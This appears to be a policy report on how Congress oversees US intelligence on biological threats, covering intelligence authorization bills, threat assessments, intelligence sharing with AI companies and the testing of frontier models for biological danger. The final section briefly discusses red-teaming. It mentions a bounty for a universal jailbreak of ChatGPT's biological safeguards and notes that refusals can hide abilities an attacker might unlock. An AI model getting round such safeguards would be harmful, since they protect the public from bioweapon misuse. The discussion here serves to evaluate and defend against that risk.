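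The provision took about three months to get from a House bill to a vote on the final text. The Senate committee reported its own bill, S. 2342, on July 17, 2025, and H.R. 5167 was introduced on September 8, according to Bill Sponsor's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a page on a legislative tracking site. The House committee published its report on November 28, and the House passed the combined defense bill on December 10 by 312 votes to 112, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The bill became law later that month.

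Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so a small provision inside one has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. However, few members are likely to study one short section of such a large bill, and negotiators can drop or rewrite it in private. For example, the House committee's proposed major changes to the use of publicly available information did not survive the negotiations.

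### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next year's bill has had more difficulty getting through Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026. It includes a section on interagency sharing of biological data and intelligence about foreign biological threats. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in a closed session on July 20. The committee's summary emphasizes AI, including more money for frontier models and stronger requirements to share information about AI threats, but lists no measure specifically about biology.

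The defense bill that would normally carry the intelligence act became unusually partisan. The House passed its version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Most Democrats voted against it because they opposed the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason.

On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page defense bill that it presented as final, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The intelligence act is again Division F of the bill. The House and Senate had not agreed on how to pass it. The House was moving the bill separately, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded, according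 to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate released its own version the same day, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and the new Congress will have to start again. Permanent duties from earlier years, including the one in section 6611, would remain in force.

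### The new majority in January 2027

Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. The Speaker appoints the members of the House Intelligence Committee, and the majority party holds the chair and most of the seats. The current chair, Arkansas Republican Rick Crawford, will therefore lose the position. His successor will have the most influence over which subjects the committee investigates, which witnesses it calls and what goes into the first draft of the yearly bill.

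The committee's powers will stay the same, but a Democratic majority may use them more forcefully against a Republican administration. For example, it could ask each of the six agencies for proof that it has appointed a biotechnology official, and issue subpoenas if the answers are late. This pressure might not produce more information, since agencies ignored the committees' questions about the Ukraine working group while Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. They may be even less willing to answer the president's opponents.

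The parties have not disagreed much about biological threats in this committee's work. H.R. 8564 had one sponsor from each party, and most members of both parties on the Senate committee voted for S. 4615. The bigger risk may be that biological threats get little time, because a new majority will have many other disputes to pursue. Wenstrup, who led the committee's public work on the subject, had already left.

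### Secrecy and outside judgment

Critics of secret oversight can argue that nobody outside the process, including voters and scientists, can tell whether it works. The most detailed instructions are in a classified annex, most required reports go only to Congress, and the committee debates its bill in private. The public record might look much as it does now even if the committee had neglected biological threats for years.

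The committee's defenders can reply that openness would help the countries it is trying to monitor. The reports in H.R. 8564 would have described gaps in American intelligence, which a foreign weapons program could use to hide. On this view, the committee exists because the public cannot safely examine the agencies itself. Crawford made this argument when the committee approved its 2027 bill, saying that the "concealed nature" of intelligence work gives members a greater duty to examine it rigorously. House rules also let the committee vote to release classified information, and the full House can decide if the president objects.

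This reply is convincing for intelligence sources, methods and gaps. It is much weaker for simple facts about compliance, such as whether an agency met a 90-day deadline, because a foreign government would learn little from them.

The reply also depends on the committee having information the public lacks, which its own members doubt. In the 2027 bill, they wrote that agencies' budget documents leave out a "significant" amount of funding and that only one intelligence agency has passed an audit without reservations, although the law has required audited accounts since 2014. If the committee cannot track agency spending in general, it may not know how much the agencies spend on biological threats. However, the public knows about these failures because the committee chose to publish them.

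Congress can keep sensitive details secret and still let outsiders check for results by requiring a public report with a classified annex. The Senate committee did this in 2026 when it requested a report on foreign cybercriminals and directed that the unclassified part be made public. Congress could do the same for biotechnology by requiring a yearly public statement of which agencies have appointed an official and which required reports are late.

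## Intelligence assessments of biological threats

The House Intelligence Committee can order an agency to study a foreign biological weapons program, but the result depends on how much the agency can find out. US agencies judge that several countries probably have such programs, but the agencies publish few details. Their latest public assessment does not connect AI to biological weapons. Congress has ordered a formal estimate of Chinese biotechnology, due by December 18, 2026. The same law abolished the intelligence center responsible for biosecurity.

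### How agencies reach a judgment

The Director of National Intelligence first ranks subjects for collection, following the president's guidance, and weighs biological weapons against missiles, terrorism, drug trafficking and many other subjects. Congress can try to raise a subject's priority. In the 2026 intelligence act, for example, it required the Director to appoint, by June 2026, a mission manager for all intelligence collection on China.

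Agencies collect information by recruiting human sources, intercepting communications, studying satellite images and reading published material such as scientific papers. Analysts compare possible explanations for the evidence and often consult outside scientists.

In a finished judgment, analysts should state how likely something is and how good their evidence is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis, assigns percentage ranges to words about likelihood. "Probably" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 percent. Confidence, which can be high, moderate or low, describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An agency can therefore think something is likely but have low confidence in that judgment, and policymakers who hear only the likelihood will overestimate how much the agency knows.

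The intelligence community delivers its judgments to policymakers in daily briefings, papers on single questions and, most formally, National Intelligence Estimates. An estimate gives the community's joint judgment on a question, with confidence levels. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinates the drafting, and agencies that disagree can record their dissent.

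The public mostly sees the Annual Threat Assessment, which a 2020 law requires. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) issued the latest one in March. In her opening statement to the House Intelligence Committee, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard (2026) said it represented the agencies' assessments, not her personal views. The assessment focuses on threats in the next year, so it is poorly suited to judging a technology that may matter more in three or five years.

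### Why biology is hard to watch

The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that the number of missiles threatening the United States will increase from more than 3,000 now to more than 16,000 by 2035, but it gives no comparable figure for any country's biological weapons. Missiles need factories, launchers and flight tests, which satellites and other sensors can observe, but a biological weapons program can operate inside a laboratory that also does medical research.

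Much of the equipment and knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. According to the 2026 assessment, state programs are pursuing new industrial processes and energy sources that could also help them make weapons against people, crops or materials. The agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies make new weapons work harder to detect and track. Intent is often what separates a weapons project from a legitimate one, and satellite images are unlikely to reveal it.

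Biological programs leave small traces. A government that can grow an organism on demand may not keep a large stockpile to find. Even after an attack, the evidence may be hard to interpret. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks* discusses European governments' finding that someone had apparently used a rare toxin to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied it. The institute argues that an unfamiliar poison and difficult forensic work can delay a clear answer, which gives an attacker time to influence the story.

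Agencies also need analysts who understand the science well enough to judge whether an experiment makes sense as, for example, vaccine research. The number of such analysts is not public. In section 6613 of the 2026 act, Congress told the Director to provide the "exact number" of people in each agency who work on biological weapons and, separately, on other biotechnology threats. Congress probably would not have required this by law if it already had reliable figures.

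### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

US agencies have disagreed for years about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In a public report from June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favored natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory incident, but for different reasons. The CIA and one other agency had not reached a conclusion. Most agencies that took a side had low confidence in their answer, but the FBI had moderate confidence.

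The CIA later changed its position on the origin of COVID-19. The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment reported that the agency now considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one (ODNI, 2025). The CIA had low confidence in this judgment when it announced it in January 2025. The passage in the assessment omits the confidence level, so a reader could easily mistake a weak preference for a firm finding.

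The two explanations also overlap. A research-related origin could mean a laboratory accident, but ODNI also uses the term for an infection that a scientist caught while collecting samples from wild animals, in which case the virus itself would be natural. Agencies that agree on the label may therefore have different events in mind.

The available facts do not establish whether COVID-19 came from a research accident or spread naturally to humans. The disease appeared in Wuhan, a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, which seems to favor an accident. However, a natural virus can travel a long way before anyone notices it. The closest known relative of the 2003 SARS virus probably came from Yunnan Province, hundreds of miles from Guangdong, where doctors first detected the disease in people. Early patient samples and laboratory records would be most likely to settle the question, but China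 has refused to cooperate fully with international efforts to find the cause.

When evidence is this thin, agencies can reach different conclusions without any of them making an obvious mistake, because each has to decide how much weight to give coincidences, past outbreaks and a government's secrecy. The number of agencies on each side is therefore a poor guide to the truth. The same problem would arise if an engineered pathogen appeared in a country that did not allow outsiders to investigate, and a president might then have to decide whether to retaliate.

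Congress responded to the dispute by demanding more disclosure. Section 6803 required the Director and the head of every intelligence agency to review intelligence on the pandemic's origin for declassification by June 16, 2026. The review had to cover research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, experiments that alter how viruses behave, funding sources for coronavirus research, and a possible natural origin. A second review had to cover Chinese officials' efforts to obstruct investigations or hide information. The Director had to publish the results, with redactions to protect sources, methods and information about Americans, and give the intelligence committees unredacted copies.

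Publication lets scientists check the agencies' reasoning, which is valuable when the agencies disagree. However, most of the subjects that Congress listed concern laboratory research or Chinese obstruction, so the released documents could make a laboratory accident look more likely than the full evidence does. Redactions may also remove the details that show whether sources could have known what they reported.

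Political pressure is another risk, because many politicians had firm views on the pandemic's origin before the agencies reached theirs. Section 6305 requires five agencies to survey the staff who produce their intelligence reports about whether they see bias or politicization in the work and which kinds of report are most prone to it. The surveys must take place at least once a year for two years. The CIA is not one of the five, but a separate yearly survey covers the whole intelligence community.

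### What the 2025 and 2026 assessments report

Both assessments describe offensive biological work by the same four countries, with small differences in wording. In 2025, ODNI described Russia's chemical and biological threat as expanding and judged that China "most likely" had capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. It also judged that Iran very likely aimed to continue researching biological agents for offensive purposes, and that North Korea might use chemical or biological weapons in a conflict or a covert attack.

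In its somewhat more detailed 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" know how to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. All three have pursued contagious pathogens, and North Korea still does. Iran still intended to research biological weapons before the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. The agencies were still monitoring what happened to its weapons work after the attack.

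Most states with chemical or biological programs have designed their weapons for limited uses, such as assassinations and special military operations, but some have recently pursued larger weapons for the battlefield. The agencies think adversaries keep these programs partly because they believe the United States and its allies have similar weapons. If so, greater openness about American biodefense research might weaken that motive, although a suspicious government could dismiss it as deception.

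Both documents often combine chemical and biological weapons in a single phrase, which makes their judgments about biological weapons hard to evaluate. The strongest evidence they cite concerns chemical weapons. Russia has used nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine since 2022. These attacks show that Russia is willing to use banned weapons, but they reveal little about the state of its biological program.

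The 2025 assessment also covered biotechnology as an industry. It reported that China intended to expand its bioeconomy to $3.3 trillion that year, was investing heavily in health and genetic data from home and abroad, and had classed genetic data as a national strategic resource. The 2026 assessment contains very little about Chinese biotechnology and omits all of these points, along with the origin of COVID-19.

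The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment covers AI and biology in separate sections. It notes that AI could help design weapons and affect cyber operations, but does not mention pathogens in that context. Its discussion of biological weapons does not mention AI and attributes biological weapons work only to states. By contrast, the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressman Brad Wenstrup Moderates Panel Discussion at the Ronald Reagan Institute* (2024), an account of the committee's first panel on AI and biology, also covers groups outside government.

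The wording of the public threat assessments has changed since that panel met in January 2024. The 2023 assessment, the latest available then, warned that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing could enable "novel biological weapons," according to *Intelligence Threat Assessment Released*, a summary in the trade newsletter WTTL. The 2026 assessment lists the same four fields but warns of "novel biological threats" and of accidents that release pathogens. The newer wording is broader, since it covers accidents as well as attacks, but also vaguer.

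The 2024 assessment came closer to treating AI and biotechnology as one problem. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) quotes the assessment's warning that both were spreading so quickly that governments and companies would struggle to shape norms for their use.

The 2026 assessment reports without qualification that states with chemical or biological programs are developing weapons that are harder to detect, treat or trace. AI might help with all three aims, but surprisingly the agencies do not discuss that possibility. They may have done so in secret, since the document offers policymakers further information in a classified setting.

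### What the 2026 act requires

In the 2026 act, Congress ordered several pieces of work on biotechnology, with deadlines counted from December 18, 2025, when the act became law.

| Section | Duty of the Director of National Intelligence | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6404 | Report on closing the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | March 18, 2026 | Intelligence and appropriations committees |
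| 6404 | Close the center | June 16, 2026 | Not applicable |
| 6613 | Plan for enough qualified staff on biotechnology threats | March 18, 2026 | No recipient named |
| 6616 | Strategy for filling intelligence gaps on Chinese investment in US biotechnology | March 18, 2026 | The president, and the intelligence and defense committees |
| 6708 | National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology | December 18, 2026 | Intelligence and appropriations committees |

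In section 6404, Congress abolished the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the post of its director. It gave most of their duties to the Director of National Intelligence, who must appoint an official to oversee them. The center was already part of ODNI, so its work did not move to another agency.

The new wording reduces the role in other ways. Congress removed the law's descriptions of the center as the government's primary organization for integrating intelligence on weapons proliferation and as the intelligence community's lead for its missions. It also replaced the center's duty to prevent and halt proliferation with a duty for the Director to "support efforts" to do so.

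Supporters can argue that the Director needs an expert team more than a separate center with its own management. The act's title for this group of changes, the Intelligence Community Efficiency and Effectiveness Act, reflects that reasoning. But an official without a center may have less staff and influence, and biosecurity may lose out when more urgent subjects arise. The section requires a count of the people still doing the work and an account of what happened to those assigned to the center on August 1, 2025, including how many left the intelligence community. These figures would show whether Congress had reorganized the work or shrunk it, but the law does not require the Director to publish them.

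The House Intelligence Committee proposed the estimate on Chinese biotechnology in section 803 of its own bill, H.R. 5167, but did not include this closure in the bill.

In addition to counting staff, the plan required by Section 6613 must identify where agencies lack expertise and how they could use special hiring powers, security clearances for outside experts, and better recruitment and retention. Within 180 days of finishing the plan, the Director must direct existing money toward getting that expertise. The section provides no new money, and it does not require the Director to send the plan to Congress, so a committee that wants the figures will have to ask for them.

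Section 6616 concerns business more than weapons. The strategy it requires must explain how agencies will learn about China's investment in US biotechnology companies and its acquisition of American intellectual property, and what extra powers or resources they need. The CIA and the intelligence offices of the Treasury, Defense, Energy and State departments must take part. Better information about who owns a company could help biodefense indirectly, for example by revealing that a supplier of sensitive equipment has ties to a foreign military.

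The estimate under section 6708 may be the most important of these documents, because agencies will have to agree on a judgment about China or explain why they can't. It covers China's progress in biotechnology and any other field the Director considers related, so the Director could include AI but does not have to. Congress did not require a public summary of the estimate's main findings, although it required one for the estimate on the Western Hemisphere that it ordered in section 6716 of the same act.

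The public might not know whether the Director has met these deadlines, as with the appointments of biotechnology officials. Congress also repealed an older reporting provision on the national security effects of emerging diseases and pandemics. The new documents mostly concern staffing and China, so they may not give Congress the information that provision was meant to provide.

### S. 4363

A pending Senate bill, S. 4363, would widen the government's next biodefense threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology and ways to modernize the related rules and programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Engineering biology means using engineering principles and systematic design tools to reprogram cells for a particular purpose. That definition seems to include many designs made with biological AI models, but probably not a chatbot's help with laboratory work.

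S. 4363 has the advantage of not being limited to one country, but it would combine judging what a foreign laboratory may be doing with deciding how to change American safety rules. Intelligence analysts can do the first job, but the second requires regulators and scientists. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### A separate estimate on AI-enabled threats

Congress could order a National Intelligence Estimate on whether hostile governments or groups are using AI to develop biological weapons. This is the question that most concerns AI policymakers, and neither the bill nor the Chinese biotechnology estimate would necessarily answer it.

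The main argument for an intelligence estimate is that the relevant evidence is scattered. AI developers such as Anthropic can see suspicious use of their own models but may not know what else a foreign institute is doing. Intelligence agencies may know about the institute without knowing about its use of AI. An estimate would combine this evidence and require agencies to state how confident they are.

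Analysts could start with indicators suggested by MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the government. Agencies could watch these indicators for signs that AI was making biological threats easier to create. MITRE's work covers only how AI might help someone produce an agent, so an estimate would also need to address how they might spread it.

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in October 2025 that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead governments to start weapons programs, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (2026). On this view, an estimate organized around AI could exaggerate the danger by focusing on what is technically possible and neglecting what governments want. Robert Kadlec, now a senior Pentagon official, is more worried, and argues in another work the center summarizes that the spread of high-security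 laboratories and secretive state-linked research is itself a security problem.

This disagreement seems to be a reason for an estimate, because intelligence agencies can find out what governments intend better than outside scholars can. The practical objections are harder to answer. An estimate can take a year, so, like the laboratory trials, it could be out of date when it appears. It would also need some of the biologists who are writing about China. With so little evidence, agencies might be as divided as they were over COVID-19, and a compromise text could hide how little they know.

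A narrow estimate would avoid some of these problems. It could examine how foreign weapons programs and terrorist groups are using AI, and leave model testing to people with access to the models. Short updates every few months would keep it current. Congress could also require a public summary, as it did for the Western Hemisphere, with the confidence level beside each judgment.

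## Sharing intelligence with other agencies and AI companies

The people who can act on a warning about a biological threat may be health officials or AI company employees without access to the classified system that holds it. AI companies see attempts to misuse their models that intelligence agencies may never hear about. Congress has required a plan for sharing intelligence on foreign biotechnological threats, and the Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed further measures on biological data and on AI companies. The proposal on AI companies mainly concerns hacking and theft, and only partly covers biological weapons.

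### A warning from an agency

Suppose the CIA learns from a source in a foreign military institute that researchers there are using an American AI model, under false names, to redesign a toxin. The model's developer could close the accounts. HHS could check whether existing tests and treatments would still work.

The CIA would classify the report, because only a few people at the institute could have revealed the project. Readers would then need a security clearance, a reason to know the contents and a secure place to read them. HHS and the largest AI companies probably have some employees with clearances, but the person best able to act may not be one of them. That person might be an engineer who investigates suspicious accounts or an epidemiologist in a state health department.

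The Senate Intelligence Committee wants leading AI vendors and researchers to get faster security clearances or one-time permission to see specific classified information. It is hard to know how much faster the process needs to be, because the government's data on how long clearances take may be unreliable, a concern the committee shares with GAO.

An agency can avoid the clearance problem by writing a second version of the report that leaves out the source. Intelligence officers call the division between the secret and shareable parts a tear line. But a version that mentions only "a foreign institute" would not help the developer find the accounts. If the report identifies the accounts and the developer closes them, the institute may realize that someone has informed on it. The CIA would have to choose between stopping the project and keeping the source, and an agency that depends on its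 sources may tend to protect them.

### A warning from a company

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a military institute's blocked grant application. Anthropic could read the research proposal, but it could not tell whether the institute had a weapons program.

Privacy law is one obstacle to passing on such a warning. The Stored Communications Act restricts when a company that carries or stores people's communications may give the contents to the government. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a months-long research project may not qualify. It is also unclear how far the 1986 act applies to chatbot conversations.

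A company that reports a user also risks liability. A scientist whom it wrongly reported might sue, and customers abroad may have further rights under their own countries' laws. Reporting could also expose trade secrets. To explain why an account looked suspicious, the company might have to describe how its filters work, and that description would help competitors and attackers if it became public.

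Even when a company reports suspicious activity, it may not learn the outcome. If the FBI confirms the suspicion with classified evidence, it may be unable to tell the company, which then cannot know whether its filter caught a real threat or blocked legitimate research.

### What the measures cover

| Measure | Status | Who shares | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6612 of Public Law 119-60 | Law | Intelligence agencies, under a plan | Foreign biotechnological threats |
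| Section 614 of S. 4615 | Pending Senate bill | The Director of National Intelligence, with other US agencies | Biological threats of all kinds, with no mention of AI |
| Section 701 of S. 4615 | Pending Senate bill | The National Security Agency, with certain AI companies | Mainly hacking, theft and sabotage |
| Senate committee's report on S. 4615 | Instruction from one committee | The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, with AI companies and researchers | Much the same as section 701 |
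| House Intelligence Committee's bill | Pending House bill | Not identified in the committee's summary | AI threats and safety, with no mention of biology in the summary |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Executive policy | The FBI and ODNI, with frontier AI companies | Use and protection of AI in national security |

Congress has enacted only one of these measures, Section 6612. It covers biotechnology, so it comes closest to meeting health officials' needs, but its plan will change little unless agencies carry it out. H.R. 8564 called for a list of existing sharing channels, which would help Congress judge whether the plan improves on them.

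### Section 614 and biological intelligence

Section 614 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, would amend the National Security Act of 1947 to add a permanent duty to share biological information. Its definition of biological intelligence includes information about biological threats that the intelligence community collects or distributes through scientific methods, such as genomic surveillance, immunological monitoring, environmental sampling and "multiomic" analysis, which combines large-scale data on, for example, genes and proteins. The threats can be to people, animals or plants, and they include natural diseases as well as engineered pathogens and toxins.

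This definition fits a virus sample from a foreign city much better than it fits the CIA source in the example above. The word "includes" allows for other kinds of information, but an agency that wanted to withhold a source's report could argue that the report did not come from a scientific method. Records of how people use AI models would fit the definition just as awkwardly.

The Director of National Intelligence would decide which agencies would benefit from biological intelligence and anonymized biological data, then send it to them. The Director would coordinate with the Secretary of Defense as the Director saw fit. The health and agriculture secretaries would have no formal part in the decision, although their departments are among the most likely to need the information. The bill sets no deadline for choosing the agencies or sending the material.

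It is also unclear how widely the committee meant the information to be shared. The bill refers to "United States agencies," which would include CDC, but the committee's report describes a decision about which parts of the intelligence community (IC) would benefit, which would not. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a summary from the office of Senator Warner, the committee's vice chairman, also describes better biological data "within the IC." The bill's wording would prevail if it became law, but a Director who preferred to share less could cite the report.

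Within one year, the Director would have to make standards for collecting and formatting the information as consistent as possible with those of other agencies. Analysts can't easily compare samples that two agencies have labeled differently. The Director would also have to help create unified access to the biological intelligence databases of the intelligence community and the Defense Department.

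The standards would have to minimize the collection of data likely to contain biological or genetic information specific to any US person, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. This limit also applies to anything agencies derive from such data. Section 614 does not ban collecting the data, set a date for deleting it, or require an outside audit.

Section 614 would not send information to companies, state health departments or foreign governments. It also would not require a report to Congress, so the intelligence committees would have to ask whether any agency had received anything useful.

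### Section 701 and the National Security Agency's pilot

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under section 701 of S. 4615, the center would have 180 days to set up a program for sharing intelligence and threat information with AI companies, and would run it for three years. It could work with companies one at a time or in groups. It would have to write procedures for removing classified information or lowering its classification, and the bill suggests tear lines, separate summaries and using company employees who have security clearances.

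The definition of threat information focuses on attacks against AI companies and their models, including network intrusions, sabotage of training data and attempts to copy a model by extracting its abilities. It also covers foreign adversaries' use of American AI for propaganda, hacking, surveillance and the design of "weapons systems." A foreign state's work on a biological weapon would seem to fit the last category, although the section never mentions biology.

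The program covers other biological threats less well because its weapons category applies only to foreign adversary countries. The center could perhaps share intelligence on a foreign terrorist group, since the program also covers "other malicious activities," but companies could use that intelligence only against foreign activity. The program would not cover an American acting alone, though the FBI could still warn a company separately. This is a serious gap for biodefense because lone actors are the attackers AI companies' safeguards are most likely to stop.

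The Senate Intelligence Committee says the program is for frontier developers, but the bill limits it to those that supply AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The bill also requires a participant to be a "United States citizen," a term that fits a person better than a company and probably needs redrafting.

Participants could share the intelligence only with intelligence agencies and other eligible companies unless NSA approved a wider disclosure. In the toxin example, the developer might discover from the closed accounts that the institute planned to order DNA from an American supplier. If warning the supplier or CDC would reveal the shared intelligence, the developer would first need NSA's permission. Some of this material needs to stay secret, but the bill sets no deadline for NSA to answer an urgent request.

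NSA's expertise suits the program's work on hacking and theft, but the agency would probably need outside biologists to judge whether a scientist's questions to a model were dangerous. The biotechnology official that the 2026 act requires NSA to appoint could be a useful link to them. The center would report the program's results to the intelligence committees 90 days before the program ended, so Congress might wait almost three years for a formal assessment.

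Section 704 would have the center offer companies and academics a place to do AI security research, including tests of models before release. The Office of Senator Warner says the purpose is to help companies prevent misuse for "foreign hacking or weapons proliferation activity." Proliferation normally includes biological weapons, so this research could also cover them.

### Other channels

In its report on S. 4615, the Senate committee also directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a part of ODNI that works against foreign spying, to write a joint strategy for exchanging information with AI companies. The committee had repeatedly heard that the government was not doing enough to engage leading companies and researchers on these risks. The strategy would include briefings for companies and voluntary reports from them.

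This channel could be more useful for biodefense than the NSA program, because it would include academic and nonprofit researchers and companies that do not sell to the government, and because the FBI investigates biological crimes. The instruction appears in one committee's report and not in the bill, so it would not have the force of a statute. The instruction's list of advanced AI abilities includes computer programming and the creation of fake media, but not biology.

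The House bill takes a similar approach in less detail. According to the House Intelligence Committee, it would write the Artificial Intelligence Security Center into law, expand its role and strengthen requirements to share information on "AI threats and safety." Safety information could include a finding that a model gives dangerous help with biology, so the House requirements could be broader than the Senate's, which focus on foreign adversaries. The committee's summary does not specify whether agencies, companies or both would have to share information.

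The bill would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Federal News Network reports that the previous administration appointed someone to this role but that it is unclear whether anyone holds it now. The officer would mainly lead the agencies' adoption of AI, not exchange warnings with developers.

The executive branch can build relationships with companies without waiting for Congress. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it directs the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, including the secretaries of state, energy and homeland security, but not to the secretaries of health or agriculture (White House, *National Security Presidential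 Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). An executive order from three days earlier calls for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Neither the memorandum nor the order seems designed to get a biological warning to a health official.

### The December 2026 text

The defense bill that the House Armed Services Committee released on December 8 contains an intelligence act, but it may not include sections 614 and 701 as the Senate committee approved them. Sources told Reuters that negotiators had removed measures to increase intelligence sharing with Israel (Zengerle, 2026, *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*). S. 4615 contained a long section on that subject. Both sections remain proposals until Congress enacts a final text.

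### Privacy objections

One objection to section 614 is that nobody can reliably anonymize human genetic data. A person's genome is nearly unique, and comparing it with relatives' data can sometimes reveal whose it is. Patient samples often contain the patient's DNA as well as the pathogen's. The bill calls for anonymized data but does not define the term.

The bill's supporters could reply that identifying an outbreak usually requires the pathogen's genome, not the patient's, and that laboratories can remove most human sequences before sharing a sample. This is a good answer if agencies actually have the sequences removed. Congress could require agencies to remove human sequences wherever possible and to delete any that remain by a fixed date.

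A broader worry is that voluntary sharing would let agencies obtain private conversations without a warrant. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes a related criticism in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

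Section 701 would not authorize any new collection of intelligence on US persons. NSA would have to consult ODNI's civil liberties officer when planning the program, but the officer could not veto anything. The bill would also exempt companies' submissions from public records laws, so users might never find out that a company had reported them. Users would be better protected by a rule that companies first send a short summary and account details, and provide full conversations only in response to a legal order. Such a rule would still allow an early warning.

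### Company objections

Companies may worry that information they share will reach competitors or lead to new regulation. Section 701 addresses both concerns by preserving trade secret protection and barring the program from setting standards for developing or deploying AI. The bar on setting standards makes the program quite different from one that requires developers to report incidents to a regulator.

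The section gives companies no immunity if a customer sues over a disclosure. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can decline to take the risk, but a cautious company might then withhold the ambiguous cases that agencies could best help it understand. In its report, the Senate committee encourages the FBI, in its strategy, to use existing processes that offer legal protection. Narrow immunity for good-faith reports of suspected weapons work would give companies more certainty, but it would leave a wrongly accused customer with fewer remedies.

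Companies outside the program have a different complaint, which is that a developer needs a contract with an intelligence agency or the Defense Department to be eligible. NSA could not favor one eligible company over another or exclude one for its political views, but these rules would not help a developer without such a contract. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company that lost its contracts this way could also lose access to warnings about foreign misuse of its models, even if millions of people still used those models. Congress could prevent this by basing eligibility on a model's abilities and number of users, while still requiring that participants can protect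 secrets.

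## Testing and oversight of AI models

Testing can reveal a dangerous ability before a developer releases a model, whereas a warning about a particular user helps only after someone has begun to misuse it. However, no federal law requires developers to test frontier models for biological danger or to withhold one that fails such a test. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to explain how they manage such risks. Most other oversight depends on developers' voluntary commitments.

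### From a test to a decision

"Biological risk" is too vague to test, so a developer starts with a threat scenario. A Belfer Center report on deterrence (2026) uses three: a lone attacker, a state that releases a pathogen designed to spread unnoticed, and a terrorist group that attacks crops. A model could be nearly useless in one scenario and dangerous in another. For example, tests of how much a model helps novices are a poor measure of how much it could help a government laboratory.

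The developer then chooses an evaluation, a set of tasks that stand in for the difficult steps in the scenario, and compares the model's result with a threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters, account monitoring, and limits on who can use the model. It should also test these safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI runs a competition that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, a single method that reliably gets around them. The developer can then release the model to everyone, release it only to approved users, or delay the release.

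Two experts could accept the same test results and disagree about a model's risk, because every step of the assessment requires judgment. Suppose that 20 percent of novices produce a workable plan with only the internet, and 30 percent do so with a new model. The developer has to decide whether that difference counts as "meaningful" help under its policy, whether a workable plan would lead to a working weapon, and whether its filters would stop enough of the people who tried.

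A delay costs the developer revenue and gives competitors time to catch up, so the people interpreting an ambiguous result have a reason to read it favorably. This is probably the best argument for involving someone from outside the company.

### What an outside evaluator needs to see

Outside evaluators need a version of the model without its safety filters, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock. They also need the version the public will use, to test how easily its filters fail. Raw test results, including transcripts, help show whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

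Setting the threshold in writing before the tests would stop the developer from moving it afterwards. Comparing the scenario with records of real misuse, such as the cases in Anthropic's September report, would show whether it resembles what people do.

Evaluators also need time. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The review covers only cybersecurity. If the White House extended it to biology, 30 days would be enough for written tests and some red-teaming, but not for a repeat of the largest laboratory trial of novices, which took eight weeks. Evaluators could start earlier on an unfinished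 version, although the final model might be more capable.

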